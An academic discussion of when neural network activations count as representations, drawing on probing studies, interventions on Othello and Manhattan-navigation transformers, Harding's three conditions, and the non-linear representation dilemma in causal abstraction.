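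A probe can miss a shape it is not designed to find. Suppose a model represents the seven days as points evenly spaced around a circle, and we fit a linear probe to predict each day's number, from 0 to 6, from its position. The probe's R² is 0.66. A researcher who saw only this score might conclude that the model represents the days imprecisely along a line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curved shapes to the smallest Llama-2 model's activations for 29,503 dated works and 17,381 American places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data. This doesn't contradict Gurnee and Tegmark's earlier result, since a linear probe can recover much of the order of points along a curve.

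Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between days on the weekday circle mean anything. If the circle represented continuous time, late on Tuesday should lie well on the way to Wednesday. In Llama-3.1-8B, mentioning a time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them by similar amounts. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, which would mean that the smooth curve earlier researchers drew through them was interpolated.

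These findings revive the argument from variety. If the weekday activations represent days, their circular arrangement is a counterexample to the claim that an activation represents a property if and only if the property corresponds to a direction. A defender of the claim could broaden it to cover any structure-preserving mapping, which would include lines, circles and clusters. But the broader claim accommodates this variety only because it excludes so little. Any two separate clusters of activations would match every yes-or-no property, since such a property has only two values.

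The variety also bears on Astobiza's claim that structural correspondence is often a mechanistic necessity, since he counts sophisticated artificial networks among the systems that can have intrinsic representations. A circle may be a convenient way to calculate which day comes three days after Friday, but Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model arranged a cyclic concept in a circle and did not use the circle for the calculation. The correspondence was real, but the model did not need it for the task. A probe or a similarity score would give the same result whether or not the model used the circle, so researchers have to change the activations to find out.

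## Use and error in trained networks

Suppose a probe has found a direction d in a layer's activations along which latitude increases. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers run the network on "Paris", stop at that layer, and replace the activation vector x with

x′ = x + αd

where the number α sets how far they move it. The remaining layers then run as usual. Researchers call this an intervention. If the activations represent latitude and the network relies on them, its answers should change as they would for a city further north. A change of some kind is not enough, because a large push in almost any direction will disturb the output. The supposed content has to predict which change occurs.

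### Othello

The best-known interventions of this kind concern the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million lists of Othello moves, which a computer had chosen at random from the legal ones. The model's vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which players can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. To check that it had not simply memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any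 game that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, not much better than linear probes of an untrained network. A non-linear probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, but on the untrained network it did hardly any better than a linear one.

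The intervention adjusted the activations until the probe's output was a board that differed in one square, for example with a black disc in place of a white one. If the altered board had N legal moves, the errors were the illegal moves among the network's N highest-ranked moves plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

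The impossible boards give the strongest evidence, because the network had never seen a game that led to one. After the intervention, its activations are wrong about the game so far, and it predicts the moves that would be legal if those activations were right. The activations therefore affect the network's moves much as the misdrawn map affects drivers' routes.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained a linear probe to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and it got up to 99.6 per cent of the squares right. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when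 m × t = −1. A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour even if the activations contain both numbers.

With this probe, adding a single vector in each layer was enough to change the network's moves. The average number of errors fell from 2.723 to 0.10 when Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

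Both sets of experiments leave open whether the activations represent a disc's colour or its owner, because at any given turn changing one also changes the other. The linear probe's success favours ownership. A more direct test would change only the activations that encode whose turn it is. If the network stores ownership, its predicted moves should stay the same, but if it stores colour, they should become the other player's legal moves.

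The network seems to use the board even in the endgame, when it may not need to. From about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has a simpler method for the endgame, when most empty squares are legal moves. But interventions on 1,000 endgames still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors.

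*MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules of the game, so that the same list of moves leads to different boards. The paper defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. This definition requires only that the information be present, so a network could meet it without using the information.

### Harding's three conditions

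Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), sets a stricter standard for representation. She divides a network at one layer into an upstream part, which turns an input into an activation vector, and a downstream part, which turns that vector into an output. A task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. She suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if three conditions hold.

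- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation vector for some input to misrepresent the property.

In one of her imagined cases, the language model BERT has to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. We can use the conditions to test this. BERT's activations must carry information about parts of speech, and removing that information should make BERT worse at the task. The activations for this sentence must also cause the downstream part to process "waltzes" as it processes verbs. If they do, moving them towards "noun" should correct the mistake.

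Each condition answers a different objection. The information condition rules out representation by stipulation. A researcher cannot make a unit represent nouns by writing "noun" beside it, the way a dinner guest can make a salt shaker stand for Madagascar. The use condition rules out correspondences that make no difference to the network, which were the basis of the non-sufficiency argument. It also gives representation a direction, because the network uses its activations to deal with sentences and not the other way round.

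The Misrepresentation condition answers the argument from misrepresentation. It is compatible with the Information condition because Information concerns the pattern over many inputs, while Misrepresentation concerns a single input. Activations can carry information about parts of speech in general and still be wrong about "waltzes". None of the conditions requires similarity or structure, so the arguments from variety and non-necessity do not apply to them. A network can meet the conditions whether it arranges a property along a line, around a circle or in separate clusters.

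Harding calls the conditions building blocks that theories can develop in their own ways, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition of misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. An Othello network might misrepresent a disc on which no legal move depends and still make correct predictions, so errors in representation need not cause errors in behaviour. But the condition requires only that error be possible, and without it we could not distinguish a state that is wrong about a disc from one that has nothing to do with the disc.

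The same paper objects that a general account of representation should not be relative to a task. Williams accepts that tasks matter but criticises Harding for letting the researcher stipulate them. If we can choose the task, we can also choose what counts as a mistake, so the account again depends on users.

### Networks that only process text

The choice of task matters most for language models whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. Williams begins with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, in which two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A clever octopus listens in on the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. Its replies about coconuts may be convincing, but it has never come across a coconut or connected one with the signal for "coconut". Bender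 and Koller argue that a text-only model is in the same position.

Anders Søgaard and others reply that a model's activations can share a structure with the world even if it was trained only on text. Williams thinks this reply is hasty, because such a match has two other possible explanations. It may be a coincidence, as Newman's result would lead us to expect. Or the activations may match the statistics of language, which match the world. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, so a model that exploits only these patterns of use will also have similar activations for similar colours, as a by-product.

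Exploitation, in Shea's sense, would rule out both explanations. Williams cites experiments by Jack Merullo and colleagues as evidence that language models can meet Shea's sensitivity condition. The experiments used questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?". At certain layers, the language model adds a particular vector to its activations, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the activations for China or Somalia, the model tended to answer "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this is at best part of the mechanism. But it suggests that some relations between activation vectors affect what the model does, unlike the colours of neurons.

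Whether a model's match with the world explains its success depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. The model's answer "Warsaw" is now wrong if its task is to name capitals, but still right if its task is to predict the next word that people would write.

Like Shea, Williams looks to the system's history to identify its task. Pre-training adjusts a model according to how well it predicts the next piece of text, whether or not that text is true. Many models are then fine-tuned to favour the kinds of answers that people rated highly for qualities such as honesty. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text, and that fine-tuning can add the task of producing true answers.

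The contrast with pre-training is less sharp than this suggests. Raters can reward only answers they believe are correct, and a rater who has not heard about Kraków will prefer "Warsaw". Williams could answer that most of the raters' beliefs about capitals are true, and that the facts help explain why raters hold them. But people also write that Paris is the capital of France because it is, so the facts shape pre-training text too. In both cases the world affects the model only through what people say about it. We face the same choice as with the frog, whose history fits both "fly" and "food".

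The task alone doesn't determine which correspondence a model exploits. Williams points out that a model that has only been pre-trained might use the real capitals as an intermediate step. To continue a text by someone with poor geography, for example, it might start from the right capital and then depart from it. He proposes a test that compares two interventions on the same layer. One moves the activations closer to the real pairs of countries and capitals, and the other moves them closer to the pairs that occur together most often in text. These pairs probably differ for Australia, since people mention Sydney more often than Canberra. The intervention that improves the model's performance more shows which correspondence the model relies on.

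Nobody had run this comparison when Williams wrote. Yida Chen and colleagues had come closest, by pushing the activations for city names towards or away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' real coordinates. Pushing them away made two language models much worse at identifying a city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams notes that the study scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had only been pre-trained. He also notes that it did not compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activations matched word statistics.

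His test needs two structures that differ, so the Othello experiments cannot settle the matter. The rules and the list of moves determine the board. Activations that match the board therefore also match a complicated fact about the list, and no intervention can improve one match without improving the other. The 20 million games were also never played on a real board. The experiments provide good evidence that the network uses a record of the position, but they do not show that a text-only network can represent anything beyond its text.

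### When any mapping will do

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions do not defend against Newman's objection if researchers may use any mapping they like. Interventions had seemed to offer a defence because a relation that someone has made up should have no effect on what a network does.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. In one task used to study it, a model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other person's name.

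1. They run the network on this sentence and on another in which the giver is the first person named.
2. At one layer, they apply an alignment map φ, which rewrites each activation vector in new coordinates without losing any information. They assign some of these coordinates to the algorithm's stored variable.
3. They replace those coordinates for the first sentence with the ones from the second.
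4. They reverse the map and let the network finish.
5. They check whether the output is now "Kristi", as it would be if they had changed the stored variable in the algorithm.

The score is the proportion of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts. Most researchers restrict φ to linear maps, though the definition of causal abstraction does not require it. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without this restriction, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves that task, given four assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable. No layer may give two inputs the same activations. For every layer, each output must be produced by some setting of that layer. Finally, the network must have enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

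The assumptions roughly explain why the result holds. Each input produces its own activation vector, so a complicated enough map can in effect look up which input the network received. Every output can be reached from every layer, so the map can also send the altered coordinates to a vector that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. Newman picked a pairing and then defined a relation that the pairing would preserve. Similarly, the map defines a variable in the network so that interventions on it produce the required outputs.

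The experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were random. A model with random weights has learned nothing about givers and receivers, so the match must have come from the map. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only for a fully trained model.

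This undermines the Othello experiments less. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to get the results of interventions right. The Othello researchers trained their probes only to read the board, so the effect on the predicted moves could have turned out differently. They did, however, choose settings such as the layer at which to begin intervening.

The obvious reply is to restrict the mappings, but it is hard to find a principle for doing so, as it is with Newman's "important" relations. There are at least four candidates.

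- Linearity: each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so information that a weighted sum can extract is easy for the next layer to use. But several layers together can also use information in other forms, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks encode information non-linearly. They also found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps can learn part of the task themselves.
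- Simplicity: we could prefer the simplest map that fits well enough. But nobody has a principled rate of exchange between simplicity and accuracy, and this is the dilemma in the paper's title.
- Generalisation: a map should work for inputs on which nobody trained it. The complicated maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the test used names that had not occurred in training.
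- Use: the network's later layers could set the limit. *Use and usability* (2026) observes that if information in one area is in a convenient format but never reaches other parts of the system, it may not count as a representation.

Use is the most attractive principle for a naturalist, because the limit then comes from the network rather than the researcher. But researchers have to intervene to find out how later layers use an activation, and they need a map to do that. Testing whether the map generalises helps, since a map that merely records the training cases should fail on sufficiently different ones. But this doesn't give a precise limit, because we still have to say how different the new cases must be. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and allow linear maps where there is independent reason to think the features are linear.

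### A wrong map or no map

A driver who tries to turn into a street that does not exist may have an inaccurate map, or she may have no map and be guessing. A network that makes the same error may also have an inaccurate map or none, and it can misrepresent the streets only if it has a map.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and others trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on lists of turns through Manhattan. The most accurate one, trained on random walks, predicted a legal turn 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried to reconstruct its implicit street map from the routes it produced. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route would not otherwise fit. The reconstructed map included streets with physically impossible orientations. When they instead used correct routes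 with random errors inserted at the network's error rate, they recovered a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's underlying map was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested, they could tell from the activations, at least 90 per cent of the time, when the taxi was there. They then selected pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When they changed the activations from one intersection to the other, the network produced the right move for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It never produced that move without the change, and did so only 8 per cent of the time when they used the vector for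 a random intersection.

The network also seems to contain the streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the network a move such as "north", and recorded which intersection's vector then grew most. This was the correct neighbour for 76.6 per cent of the streets, and the correct neighbour was among the top five for 93.3 per cent.

The researchers trace the illegal turns to the network's mistakes about where the taxi is. The network has to fit thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, so the directions that represent them overlap. Late in a long ride, far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection becomes weaker, and the signal for another can exceed it. The network may then choose a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the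 share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

This network therefore has a good map but sometimes misplaces the taxi on it. Cummins's distinction between target and content describes this error well. The target is the taxi's current intersection, and the content is whichever intersection the activations specify. A map reconstructed from the routes mixes errors about the streets with errors about the taxi's position, so it could look incoherent even though the network's own map is good.

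"No map" is closer to the truth for networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. In two such networks, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections, and the networks almost never reached their destinations after forced detours. Yet both had activations that tracked the direction of the destination and influenced the route. A network can thus represent one property of its surroundings and hardly represent another. A network that makes an illegal turn because it has no state for a street has not misrepresented that street.

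Even the network with a good map may not use the correspondence it contains. A probe could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude from its vector with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.53 for latitude in an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues have shown that the network uses the connections between intersections, but they say they have not shown that it uses this geographic layout. A network can use a diagram of connections, like the London Underground map, without using distances.

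In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary positions, and it learned to predict orbits accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should be able to predict the remaining forces from a few examples. The transformer predicted them poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data.

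If the network had a single wrong theory of gravity, the same wrong formula should have appeared each time. The changing formulas suggest that it had no theory of gravity, but it need not have misrepresented the planets. Kepler could predict orbits without a concept of gravitational force, and a network trained only on positions may never have exploited any correspondence with force. If so, it had no content about force that could be wrong before the new training began.

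Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They trained networks on small sets of examples in which each board had an arbitrary label, and checked which other boards received the same label. The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike, even when the discs were in different places. This result could be consistent with the earlier interventions, despite the apparent conflict, if a network uses the full board to work out the legal moves and then relies mainly on those moves when it learns a new task.

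The taxi network shows how both can be true. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar activations, although the network could still tell them apart. They argue that this makes the network more robust, because it is most likely to confuse intersections with the same legal turns. When it does, its activations misrepresent the taxi's position, but the next turn is still legal, and the network usually recovers the correct position within a few moves.
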